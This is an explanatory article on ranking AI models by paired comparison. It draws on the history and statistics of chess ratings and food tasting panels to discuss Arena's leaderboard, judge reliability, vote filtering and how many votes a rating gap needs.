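# Ranking AI models by paired comparison: lessons from sports ratings and food tasting panels

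## How paired comparisons become ratings

Paired comparison ranks things that people can judge side by side but cannot easily measure. Each comparison is a judgement or contest between two items that yields a winner or a tie. Statisticians use these results to estimate each item's rating, a number for its strength. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses ranging from journal citations and animal behaviour to wine, universities and typefaces.

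People have also used the method to rank AI models since 2023. Arena, a public website and company that began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, shows visitors two answers to the same request and asks which is better. It then turns millions of these choices into one score per model. Arena was previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. Chess federations have rated players from head-to-head results for decades, and food scientists have long run blind taste comparisons. Both have had to deal with unreliable judges, uneven pairings, ties, scales that shift over the years and competitors who bend the rules, and model leaderboards now have the same problems. Whether the old remedies work for AI models depends on how similar the three practices are.

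### A chess game, a tasting and a battle

In a rated chess game, two people compete and the rules determine the winner. An arbiter may step in over an illegal move, but nobody has to judge who played better. The organiser reports a win, a draw or a loss, worth 1, ½ or 0 points, and the federation uses the points to calculate a change in rating. Tournament organisers seed players by rating, and titles such as grandmaster depend on it. In its regulations, the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), says the system's function is "to produce measurement information of the best statistical quality".

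In a blind taste comparison, the competitors are food samples and the judges are a sensory panel, a group of trained assessors or ordinary consumers who evaluate products under controlled conditions. A panellist tries two samples without knowing which is which and names the one they prefer, or the one that seems sweeter or smoother. The experimenter records the choice.

The purpose of a tasting result depends on the type of panel. *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, by the statistician Ralph Bradley (1953), describes four types. Small research panels, preferably of three to ten good judges, look for differences that a new package, storage method or insecticide may have caused. Long-standing panels help maintain the quality of an existing product. Large untrained panels state their preferences, and are useful only if they represent the relevant market. Official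 graders give absolute scores on a scale that has to stay consistent for years, while most other purposes require only a comparison of the products being tasted. *Procedures for the Sensory Evaluation of Horticultural Crops*, by Heintz and Kader, similarly distinguishes laboratory panels, which detect and describe differences, from consumer panels, which indicate preferences.

In an Arena comparison, called a battle, a user types a request and two models with hidden names each write an answer. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), follow-up requests go to the same two models until the user votes. The site then reveals the names and draws new models for the next reply. A user who cannot choose can vote for a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the names were still hidden when the user voted, so comparing two models picked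 by name does not affect the leaderboard.

In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and on 12 May it began counting the votes from them, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These battles include the earlier conversation, and they tend to have longer queries, harder prompts and more coding.

Arena's voters most resemble the large untrained consumer panel, except that nobody selects them to represent a market. Unlike tasters, they also set the task. One voter asks for a wedding toast and another for help with a broken spreadsheet, and both votes go into the same overall score.

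On 18 November 2026 the main leaderboard, Text Arena, covered 422 models and was based on 9,191,536 votes (Arena, 2026). In June 2026 Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the whole platform had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. AI companies test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and some pay Arena for evaluations. In June 2025 LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how companies train models and which ones they release.

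Some of Arena's newer rankings rely less on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, scores models on long tasks partly by how users behave, such as whether they download the resulting file. AutoEvals, which Arena's *Product Changelog* dates to 30 July 2026, rank models using reward models, which are AI models trained on past votes to predict which answer people would prefer. The text leaderboard still depends on people choosing between two answers.

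The rules of chess decide who wins, whereas the results of food tastings and Arena comparisons depend on the judges' preferences, and a different panel could just as validly have chosen the other roast or answer. A chess rating therefore describes the player, while a taste or Arena rating describes both the item and the people who judged it. Some Arena requests do have a correct answer, which a careful voter may check, but the rating is still calculated from the votes. Chess is probably more useful for learning about pairing, arithmetic and cheating, and food tasting for learning about judges.

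### Where the formulas came from

The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the oldest of the models in 1927, for judgements of sensations. Two years later the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed another to rate the players in a chess tournament. It gave each player a number for *Spielstärke*, or playing strength. Hamilton and colleagues find little further development for about the next 25 years.

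In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's formula, which is now named after them. They were working on taste tests for food. Bradley was at the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station in Blacksburg, and wrote his 1953 paper under a contract with the federal Bureau of Agricultural Economics. In it he thanked Terry and three others for help with the station's "studies of statistical methods for taste testing". In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) also traced his interest to taste testing, and repeated the small example from the 1952 paper, in which two tasters compared pairs of pork roasts from hogs on three different diets.

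Bradley's reasons for using pairs were practical. Tasters use numerical scales differently, some spreading their marks over the whole range and others keeping to one part of it. Bradley quoted two writers on laboratory tasting, Harrison and Elder, who called the scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between the scores of two samples would shrink once a better third sample was added. Taste fatigue also limits how many samples a panellist can handle in one sitting. Choosing between two samples requires no scale and very little memory. Readers who marked chatbot answers out of ten would presumably use the scale inconsistently in much the same way.

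Modern chess ratings go back to Arpad Elo, an American physicist who set out his method in a 1978 book. The Elo system changes a player's rating after each result by an amount that depends on the gap between the actual and the expected score. Elo calculated the expected score from the normal curve, which Thurstone had used for sensations. The handbook of FIDE (2003) still described the rating formula as "derived from the normal distribution function". Zermelo had also devised his formula for chess, but it became known through food tasting.

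### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive number, its strength. If item A has strength a and item B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a strength, and the odds that A beats B are the ratio of A's strength to B's. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four, on average. Multiplying every strength by ten leaves the odds unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the scale by convention. Bradley and Terry made the strengths add up to 1.

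Hamilton and colleagues collect more than a dozen justifications for the Bradley-Terry formula. The simplest, from the statistician I. J. Good in 1955, starts from chains of comparisons. If the odds of A beating B are 2 to 1 and the odds of B beating C are 3 to 1, Good required the odds of A beating C to be the product, 6 to 1, and he required the same of every chain of three items. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds for A against B plus the log-odds for B against C must equal the log-odds for A against C. This can hold for every chain only if each log-odds is the difference between two scores, one for each item, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The same rule lets a leaderboard rank two models that have never been compared directly, because each has been compared with others and the odds multiply along the chain.

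Bradley analyses a taste test in which tasters made 372 comparisons among four variations of one product. Variation 2 won 205 of its 261 comparisons, and variation 1 won 66 of 251. Nobody compared variations 3 and 4 with each other. Fitting the model means finding the strengths at which each variation's expected number of wins equals its actual number. This requires only the number of comparisons between each pair and each variation's total wins. About ten rounds of adjustment, starting from equal strengths, give 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143 for variations 1 to 4.

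With these strengths, variation 2 should beat variation 1 in 83% of comparisons, since 0.519 / (0.519 + 0.108) = 0.83. The tasters preferred it in 112 out of 140, or 80%. The strengths also predict that variation 3 should beat variation 4 about 62% of the time, although nobody tasted that pair. Bradley then tested the model's fit by comparing the observed and expected choices over all the pairs. The test statistic was 2.02, below the 5.99 threshold for doubting the model at the usual 5% level. He reports that in his "fairly extensive experience" with food and consumer data, the model usually fitted well, and that when it failed, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

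### The Elo scale and the Thurstonian alternative

Strengths such as 0.519 and 0.108 are awkward to publish, so chess and Arena use a logarithmic scale on which equal gaps stand for equal odds. An item's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant that puts the numbers in a convenient range. If d is A's rating minus B's, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

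Variation 2 of the taste test is rated about 270 points above variation 1 on this scale. In chess, the formula is only an approximation. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes it as a close match to the official tables but instructs officials to use the tables as printed.

Thurstone's approach begins inside the judge's head. In a Thurstonian model each item produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution around the item's true position, and the judge picks whichever impression is stronger at that moment. A weaker item sometimes wins because it happened to make an unusually good impression while its rival made a poor one. In the simplest version, where all impressions vary equally and independently with standard deviation s,

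P(A beats B) = Φ(d / (s√2))

Here d is the distance between the two true positions, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 appears because the difference between two impressions varies more than either impression alone.

The two models are close relatives. Bradley showed, on a suggestion from the statistician R. A. Fisher, that replacing the normal curve in Thurstone's model with a very similar bell-shaped curve produces the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. With s set at 200 points, the formulas give these win rates:

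| Rating gap | Odds, Bradley-Terry | Win rate, Bradley-Terry | Win rate, Thurstonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| 100 points | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% | 63.8% |
| 200 points | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| 800 points | 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 99.8% |

The choice between the Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian models hardly matters for rating gaps of up to 200 points, and Hamilton and colleagues confirm that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. The models differ in how often they predict rare upsets. At a gap of 800 points, the weaker side wins about once in 100 comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model and about once in 430 under the Thurstonian model.

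The leading AI models have similar ratings. In November 2026 the first two entries on Arena's text leaderboard, both versions of Google's Gemini 4, had 1,526 and 1,521 points. With a gap of 5 points, the leader is expected to win 50.7% of their battles, setting ties aside. The model in fifteenth place, at 1,491, is still expected to win 45% of its battles against the leader. A user would need a much larger gap to notice the difference in a handful of conversations. For example, Granite 4.1 8B, a small model at 1,305 points, is expected to lose to the leader about 78% of the time.

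Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. FIDE calls its own scale arbitrary, and an Arena score of 1,526 isn't comparable to a chess rating of 1,526. Some records also don't determine a rating. A player who wins every game could be 500 points better than the opposition or 5,000, and FIDE's table lists a notional difference of 800 for a perfect score.

The Elo system adds a rule for updating. After each game

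new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

where K sets how far one result can move a rating. Take K = 20 and a player rated 1,800 who meets one rated 1,600. The gap of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76. If the stronger player wins, the rating rises by 20 × (1 − 0.76) = 4.8 points. A draw costs 5.2 points and a loss 15.2. If the two ratings are right, small gains and occasional large losses cancel out over many games, and if the stronger player is worth more than 1,800, the gains win out and the rating climbs. FIDE describes K as a stabilising influence: with K = 10 a rating "turns over" in approximately 75 games, and with K = 25 in 30. Arena describes its scores as similar to Elo ratings, but it fits a Bradley-Terry model to all its votes together instead of adjusting scores battle by battle.

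### What the formulas assume

A set of 422 AI models has 88,831 possible pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own win rate. The Bradley-Terry model replaces all these win rates with 421 gaps between ratings on one scale. It can do so only because it assumes that each item has one strength, which stays the same whatever the opponent or judge.

The 1952 comparisons of pork roasts already violated this assumption. Each taster compared every pair of diets five times, so each diet came up ten times per taster. The first taster chose the roast from diet 1 once in ten, and the second chose it seven times in ten. Bradley estimates diet 1's strength as 0.05 for the first taster and 0.53 for the second. Pooling the two sets of choices yields 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33 for the three diets, differences so small that chance could easily explain them. The pooled ratings describe neither taster, because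 both had clear preferences but disagreed with each other. Thirty comparisons are very few, but more from the same two people would only have given a more precise average of their opposed tastes. An overall score on Arena averages over far more people and over their different requests.

Giving each item a single strength also implies a consistent order. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the counterexample of rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other, so no list of scores can reproduce the results.

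The standard calculation also treats results as independent, meaning that once the strengths are fixed, one outcome does not help predict the next. Taste fatigue makes this assumption less accurate, since a tired panellist judges the tenth pair differently from the first. So does an Arena voter who casts fifty votes with the same idea of a good answer, because those votes carry less information than fifty votes from different people. Fang and colleagues note that the choice of which items to compare must also not depend on how strong they are, a related condition that is easier to overlook.

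Each competitor's strength must also stay constant while the results accumulate. Samples from one batch of sauce change little in an afternoon. Chess players improve and age, so the Elo system gradually reduces the influence of old results. An AI model with fixed weights should be the most stable of the three, but the voters and their requests change. When Arena began counting votes from converted chats in May 2026, it warned that the scores of existing models might shift slightly, though the models themselves had not changed.

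Finally, the formulas give a result the same weight whether or not it reflects an honest comparison. A chess player may lose on purpose. A taster who notices no difference may name a sample anyway, to be helpful. An Arena voter may recognise a favourite company's model by its style and vote for it without reading the other answer.

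## Choosing the judges and checking their reliability

Food laboratories use trained assessors to detect and describe differences, and consumers to state preferences. *Laboratory methods for sensory analysis of food* (Poste, Mackie and colleagues, 1991), a manual from Canada's agriculture department, gives typical panel sizes. One to three highly trained experts judge the quality of products such as wine, tea and coffee, and a trained panel of 10 to 20 people measures changes in a product's attributes. An in-house panel of 25 to 50 people predicts whether the public will like a product, and a panel of more than 100 consumers measures the public's reaction directly.

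Food laboratories use trained assessors to detect differences and untrained consumers to measure preferences, because training makes a person better at the first job and worse at the second. An assessor who has learned to notice a faint bitterness and set their own liking aside no longer has the preferences of an ordinary shopper. Untrained consumers lack a shared vocabulary, so two people who call a sauce "heavy" may mean different things. A few sharp judges can establish that two sauces differ, but finding out what share of a population prefers one requires a sample of that population, including people with less sensitive palates.

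### Screening, coding and monitoring

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out rules for selecting and training assessors in *Sensory analysis* (2023), standard number 8586. It covers screening tests for colour vision, taste, smell, texture and hearing, and for the ability to describe perceptions. Candidates who pass then practise detecting a stimulus, distinguishing its levels of intensity and using scales. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, an expert assessor needs further training, validation and considerable experience, and must assess consistently.

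Many laboratories screen candidates with a triangle test, in which two of three samples are identical and the candidate has to pick the odd one out. Someone who can't taste the difference still has a one in three chance of guessing correctly, so one correct answer proves little. *The sequential selection of judges for organoleptic testing* (1951), a thesis from Virginia Tech, where Bradley was then working on taste tests, adapted a method from factory inspection, in which an inspector draws items from a batch one at a time and stops as soon as the count of defects is clearly high or clearly low. The thesis treated a candidate's wrong answers as the defects. The laboratory decides beforehand what risk it will accept of passing a poor judge or failing a good one, which may depend on how many candidates and how much time and food it has.

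Suppose the laboratory wants to separate guessers, who are right a third of the time, from good judges, who are right two thirds of the time, with at most a 5% risk of either mistake. Each correct answer doubles the odds that the candidate is a good judge, and each wrong answer halves them. The candidate passes after getting five more answers right than wrong, and fails after getting five more wrong than right. About 3% of guessers would pass, and about 3% of good judges would fail. The average candidate of either type needs about 14 trials, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 30.

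The laboratory has to keep the judges from learning what they are tasting. Poste and colleagues advise labelling samples with random three-digit numbers, because people tend to associate "1" or "A" with "best". They also advise keeping anyone directly involved in the experiment off the panel, and seating the panellists in separate booths so that they cannot influence one another. Arena hides the models' names but labels the two answers "Model A" and "Model B", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. In May 2026 Arena reported that the votes from its converted chats favoured Model A, and added a correction to its calculation. Model A is also the answer on the left, so either the letter or the position could be responsible.

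Panel members are screened once but monitored for as long as the panel works. *Sensory analysis* (ISO 11132, 2021) gives guidelines for measuring the performance of a descriptive panel and each of its members. The previous edition (2012) defined performance to include telling stimuli apart, using a scale properly and using attributes in the same way as other assessors. Panel leaders use the results to decide whom to retrain or drop. The guidelines apply only to descriptive panels. In a consumer survey, a person who disagrees with the others has made no error, and removing such people would change the survey's result.

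### The same wine three times

A judge's agreement with the rest of the panel can be misleading, because the whole panel may share a bias. A more basic test is to repeat a sample in secret and check whether the judge rates it consistently. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, ran this test on 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines, including three samples poured from the same bottle.

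When judges scored the same wine three times, about 10% of them kept their scores within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked.

These judges scored wines on a scale in a long session, the two conditions that led Bradley to prefer pairs. Hodgson's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an expert would reverse a choice between two glasses. A leaderboard could still use his method by showing voters pairs of answers they judged the previous week, with the sides swapped, and counting how often their votes changed. This check could be used alongside the placebo pair, which offers two identical samples.

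### Repeated votes by one judge

A judge can also be perfectly consistent and still supply less information than the number of votes suggests. If judges have different tastes, their pooled votes vary more than the same number of independent votes would, which statisticians call overdispersion. The design effect measures how much more:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of votes per judge, and r is the correlation between two votes by the same judge. The formula comes from the variance of the sum of a judge's m votes. Each vote contributes its own variance, plus r times that variance for each of the other m − 1 votes. Dividing the total number of votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative.

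If two models are level overall, but half of the voters choose the first model 60% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time, r is 0.04. If the split is 70% and 30%, r is 0.16. With 20 votes per voter, the design effect in the second case is 1 + 19 × 0.16 = 4.04, so 1,000 votes give as much information as about 248 independent votes. The margin of error on the win rate is then ±6.2 percentage points instead of ±3.1. The table shows how many independent votes 1,000 votes are equivalent to in other cases.

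| Votes per voter | Voters | Equivalent independent votes, r = 0.04 | Equivalent independent votes, r = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 862 | 610 |
| 20 | 50 | 568 | 248 |
| 100 | 10 | 202 | 59 |

One person's votes never count as more than 1/r independent votes, however many they cast, where r is the correlation between their votes. That limit is 25 votes in the case with the weaker correlation and about 6 in the case with the stronger one. This is why a consumer test recruits a hundred people for one tasting each rather than ten people for ten tastings each.

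On Arena the loss is probably smaller than the table suggests, because a voter who casts 20 votes rarely sees the same pair of models twice. The votes are still correlated to the extent that the voter always rewards the same thing, such as length or a friendly tone. Outsiders can't measure this correlation. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's public data do not identify the voters and that one person may have cast many of the votes.

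### Careless voters and honest disagreement

Arena's users come for free access to the models, and they don't have to vote carefully. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated careless voting by replacing some of 55,000 published votes on 64 models with random ones. They treated the ranking from the original votes as correct. With 10% random votes, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th place to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in 21st.

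Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%, so a model that should win 76% of its battles against a rival wins 73.4% when a tenth of the votes are coin flips. The measured rating gap shrinks from 200 points to 176, but the order survives because all gaps shrink in much the same way. The changes of rank, with one model rising and the other falling, must therefore come mainly from chance, which matters less as votes accumulate. The models in the 55,000-vote dataset had about 1,700 battles each on average, compared with roughly 40,000 on Text Arena in November 2026, so random voting is now a danger mostly for new models with few votes. A lazy voter who always picks the longer answer does more lasting harm, because that habit favours models that write longer answers and more votes do not cancel it out.

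Nobody knows how many Arena voters are careless, and individual careless votes are hard to spot. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students, who were committed to the task and had unlimited time, to judge answers to open questions such as how to improve the education system. The students rated thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The highest value for any quality and any pair of models was 0.27, and several were below zero. A filter that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would therefore have removed conscientious people. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing users across all their votes instead, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models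 are better overall.

Arena now filters votes in three ways. It strengthened the filters for identity leaks and duplicates in July 2025, and added the one for anomalous voters two months later:

- **Identity leaks.** An AI classifier finds conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal itself, for example by asking its name. Arena discards these votes, which are under 4% of the total. This is the equivalent of removing a taster who has seen the label.
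- **Duplicates.** For the most frequently repeated prompts, the top 0.5%, Arena keeps a limited number of votes and drops the rest, about 10% of all votes. A thousand votes on one popular riddle are correlated in the same way as a thousand votes by one person.
- **Anomalous voters.** Arena removes the votes of users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal, on the grounds that such votes are arbitrary.

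In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently across all votes, and the rankings barely changed. This is reassuring about the filters, but it doesn't measure the carelessness they miss. The filter for anomalous voters comes closest to the monitoring of a sensory panel, but it can exclude people who vote unusually without being careless. ISO avoids this risk by leaving consumers out of its guidelines. Arena published no threshold with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how many such voters it excludes. Arena also has no equivalent of the triangle test, and it counts votes from first-time visitors.

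### How repeatable AI judges are

Many evaluations replace the human voter with an AI judge, a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. An AI judge suits Hodgson's test because it doesn't remember the previous round. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. Verdicts on most pairs were nearly unanimous, but on eight of the 29, more than 20% differed from the most common one. Yagubyan had chosen answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between repeats, so the change in order may have caused some of the reversals.

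Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models judge the same pairs of chatbot conversations three times. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. It scored 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, and the other two scored 0.27 and 0.51. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. All the judges in the two studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the current leading models may well be more consistent.

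Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict makes it more reliable. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the verdict of all 50 runs 95% of the time. When Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges had to spot summaries that contradicted their source, taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. Switching off the randomness in a model's output makes its verdicts look steadier, but accuracy was slightly lower than for an ordinary single run. A majority vote over one model's runs still reflects only that model's judgment. Yagubyan's two judges came from the same company, yet their majority verdicts agreed on only 76% of the pairs.

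AI judges do much better on narrow questions. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software design, AI judges checked each of 39,698 combinations of answer and criterion nine separate times, deciding whether the answer met the criterion. All nine decisions agreed in 85.8% of cases. A single AI judgment agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other. The division of labour in food testing seems to apply here too, since judges can agree on whether a defined attribute is present but not on a favourite.

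Even small inconsistencies in judging can affect a ranking when the entrants are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, had one AI judge mark the same answers ten times. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the whole range of scores, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

If several judges compare the same items, a statistical model can estimate how reliable each one is without knowing the right answers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, multiply the rating gap in the Bradley-Terry model by a sensitivity g for each judge:

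P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g·d/400))

When two items' ratings differ by 200 points, a judge with a sensitivity of 1 prefers the better item 76% of the time. A judge with a sensitivity of 2 behaves as if the gap were 400 points and prefers it 91% of the time, while one with a sensitivity of 0 chooses at random. The calculation estimates the ratings and sensitivities that together best explain the votes, so insensitive judges have little influence on the ranking.

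Xu and colleagues also simulated analyses that ignore these differences. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, contained it less often, and the shortfall grew as votes were added. Win rates averaged over more and less discerning judges don't follow the Bradley-Terry curve, so the ratings stay slightly wrong however many votes there are, while the intervals around them keep narrowing.

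In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried a similar model on eight small AI judges that compared summaries of news articles. Weighting the judges by estimated reliability raised the correlation with human rankings from 0.494 to 0.505. The best single judge reached 0.504, so the main benefit was identifying which judges to trust without collecting human scores. The reliability estimates closely tracked how rarely a judge's verdicts formed cycles.

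Both methods reward consistency, but consistent judges can still be wrong. Qian and colleagues point out that if most judges share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, no calculation based on their votes alone can distinguish them from a correct majority. On Arena, the method would also need many votes from each identified voter. Applied to people's preferences, it would give less weight to anyone whose taste fits the common ranking poorly. That suits a panel of assessors, but on a consumer panel it would discount a minority that could include the few voters who know the subject.

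### What kind of panel Arena has

A consumer panel is useful if its members resemble the people whose preferences matter. In the 1960s the US Army's laboratories at Natick, Massachusetts, tested soldiers' food on volunteers from their own staff. Kamen, Peryam and colleagues surveyed 400 of these tasters in *Studies on Acceptance Testing Methodology*. Only 35 were serving in the military, 224 were college graduates, and 279 had never lived on field rations for as long as three days. The researchers also suspected that people volunteered for foods they liked and avoided others. They planned to test whether any of this affected the ratings, but administrative problems stopped the work.

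The Natick laboratory knew who its tasters were, but Arena's voters are anonymous and set their own tasks. They are a very large consumer panel for finding out which model Arena's visitors prefer for the things they ask there. They can hardly serve as a panel for office workers or the general public, because nobody knows how they differ from those groups. A rival voting site run by Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, is closer to the Natick arrangement because it takes its users' professions from their résumés. Scale Labs has analysed by profession 108,176 prompts from the site's battles.

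One advantage of letting voters write the prompts is that people who ask about their own work often know enough to judge the answer, while a hired panel might not. But people also ask about things they don't know. A patient who asks about a drug interaction can judge whether the answer is clear, but not whether it is safe. Checking safety is a job for assessors, and a laboratory would screen candidates for the ability to do it. It could ask them to compare pairs of answers in which one contains a known error, using the same sequential test it uses for tasters.

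Arena selects prompts instead of people. Since November 2025, its expert category has included the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specialised reasoning, according to Arena. This selection changes the results considerably. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, based on data from 1 December 2025, compares Claude Opus 4.5 with Grok 4.1. On general prompts they scored 1,460 and 1,465, which gives Opus an expected 49% of their battles. On expert prompts they scored 1,545 and 1,440, which gives Opus 65%. The general scores would have given a specialist almost no help in choosing between these models. The expert scores are less precise, because with 5.5% of the votes, confidence intervals are about four times as wide.

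LMArena attributes the larger gap to experts' higher standards. The expert category can't establish that, because it also counts a student who pastes in an examination question as an expert. The gap may be larger because hard questions reveal differences between models that easy ones don't, whoever is judging. To separate the two explanations, LMArena would have to show the same answers to specialists and ordinary users and compare their votes.

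## Deciding which pairs to compare, how often and in what order

Text Arena's 9.2 million votes average only about 103 for each of its 88,831 possible pairs of models, too few to tell apart two models of similar strength. Tasting laboratories can collect far fewer judgments because of taste fatigue. Organisers therefore have to choose which pairs to compare. Their choice determines how precise the ratings are, and sometimes changes the ratings themselves.

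### How many votes a gap requires

Votes between two equally strong items behave like coin flips, so after n votes the win rate has a standard error (its typical chance deviation) of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, each rating point changes the expected win rate by 0.144 percentage points. Dividing the standard error by this slope converts it into points:

standard error of the gap = 347/√n

A thousand decisive votes give a standard error of about 11 points and a 95% confidence interval of ±21.5. Halving the interval takes four times as many votes.

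To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between two models at the usual 5% significance level, an organiser needs a standard error no larger than the gap divided by 2.8. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.) Detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 9,500 votes between the two models.

| True gap | Stronger item's win rate | Direct decisive votes needed |
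|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | 37,900 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 2,370 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 380 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 98 |

A panel of 100 consumers can detect a preference of 64% to 36%, but it will usually miss one of 53% to 47%. The top two models on Text Arena were 5 points apart in November 2026, and confirming that gap by comparing the two models directly would take nearly 38,000 decisive votes. Ties and repeated votes by the same people raise the number of votes needed.

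A vote between mismatched items is less informative because the result is nearly certain beforehand. The information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the stronger item's win rate. Compared with a vote between equals, a vote carries a third as much information at a rating gap of 400 points and 4% as much at 800 points.

A small leaderboard can still establish large gaps. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 language models analyse data that users supplied, and collected 2,038 votes from 779 users in four months. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points, with a 95% interval of 73 to 196. The models in fifth to seventh place were within 18 points of one another, far too close to separate with so few votes. Claude Sonnet 5 took part in only 102 comparisons, and its interval was 146 points wide, compared with about 135 from the formula for that number of votes.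 The number of comparisons per model ranged from 102 to 551, partly because the user chose one of the two models in each comparison.

### Round robins, blocks, Swiss rounds and ladders

In a full round robin, every item meets every other item equally often. Bradley notes that balanced designs are more efficient when the experimenter is equally interested in all the items and all the comparisons. Their drawback is the number of comparisons they require, since t items form t(t − 1)/2 pairs.

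Food scientists reduce the work with balanced incomplete blocks. Each taster receives only some of the samples, and the experimenter chooses the sets so that every pair of samples appears together equally often. With seven samples and seven tasters, for example, each taster can rank three samples:

124, 235, 346, 457, 561, 672, 713

Every sample appears three times and every pair exactly once. The seven tasters try 21 servings in total, half the 42 needed to taste the 21 pairs separately. This reduction depends on each taster comparing several samples in one sitting, so that differences between tasters affect all the samples in a set alike. Both models in an Arena battle answer the same prompt, which likewise removes differences between prompts, but only within that battle. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a description of one of Arena's public datasets, different pairs of models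 almost never receive the same prompt.

Chess tournaments with many entrants use Swiss pairing. In each round, the organiser pairs players who have the same or nearly the same score and have not already met. With 64 players, a round robin takes 63 rounds and 2,016 games, while a nine-round Swiss takes 288 games. If there are no draws, only one player can have a perfect score after six rounds, so the method finds a winner quickly, but it ranks everyone else much less precisely. Nine decisive games against equal opponents give a standard error of about 116 points in a player's rating, which is one reason federations combine results from many tournaments.

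Swiss pairing also produces close contests, which carry the most information per game. Even so, a leaderboard gains less from comparing mainly neighbours than this suggests. Suppose 21 models are spaced 20 points apart, 400 points from top to bottom, and the organiser has 20,000 decisive votes to distribute. The table compares a round robin with two schedules that use fewer pairs: a ladder, in which each model meets only its neighbours, and a single baseline, in which every model meets only the one in the middle.

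| Schedule | Pairs compared | Votes per pair | Standard error, neighbours | Standard error, top against bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 210 | 95 | 12 to 13 points | 13 points |
| Single baseline | 20 | 1,000 | 11 to 18 points | 18 points |
| Ladder | 20 | 1,000 | 11 points | 49 points |

The ladder, which compares only neighbours in the ranking, gives each neighbouring pair ten times as many direct votes as the round robin but measures the gap between them only slightly better. In the round robin, both neighbours also meet the same 19 other models, and those results are indirect evidence of which neighbour is stronger. On the ladder, the top and bottom models can be compared only by adding up the 20 gaps between them, so the errors accumulate. Pairing close rivals has a clearer advantage when the models' ratings span much more than 400 points, because a round robin then uses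 many of its votes on pairs whose winner is easy to predict.

### Stopping when a pair is settled

An organiser can save more judgements by ending each comparison as soon as the answer is clear. Adaptive designs do this, and also use the results so far to choose the next pair. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) combines a sorting algorithm with a sequential test related to the one used to screen tasters. Sorting 422 models takes fewer than 4,000 pairs, because the algorithm skips any pair whose order follows from earlier answers.

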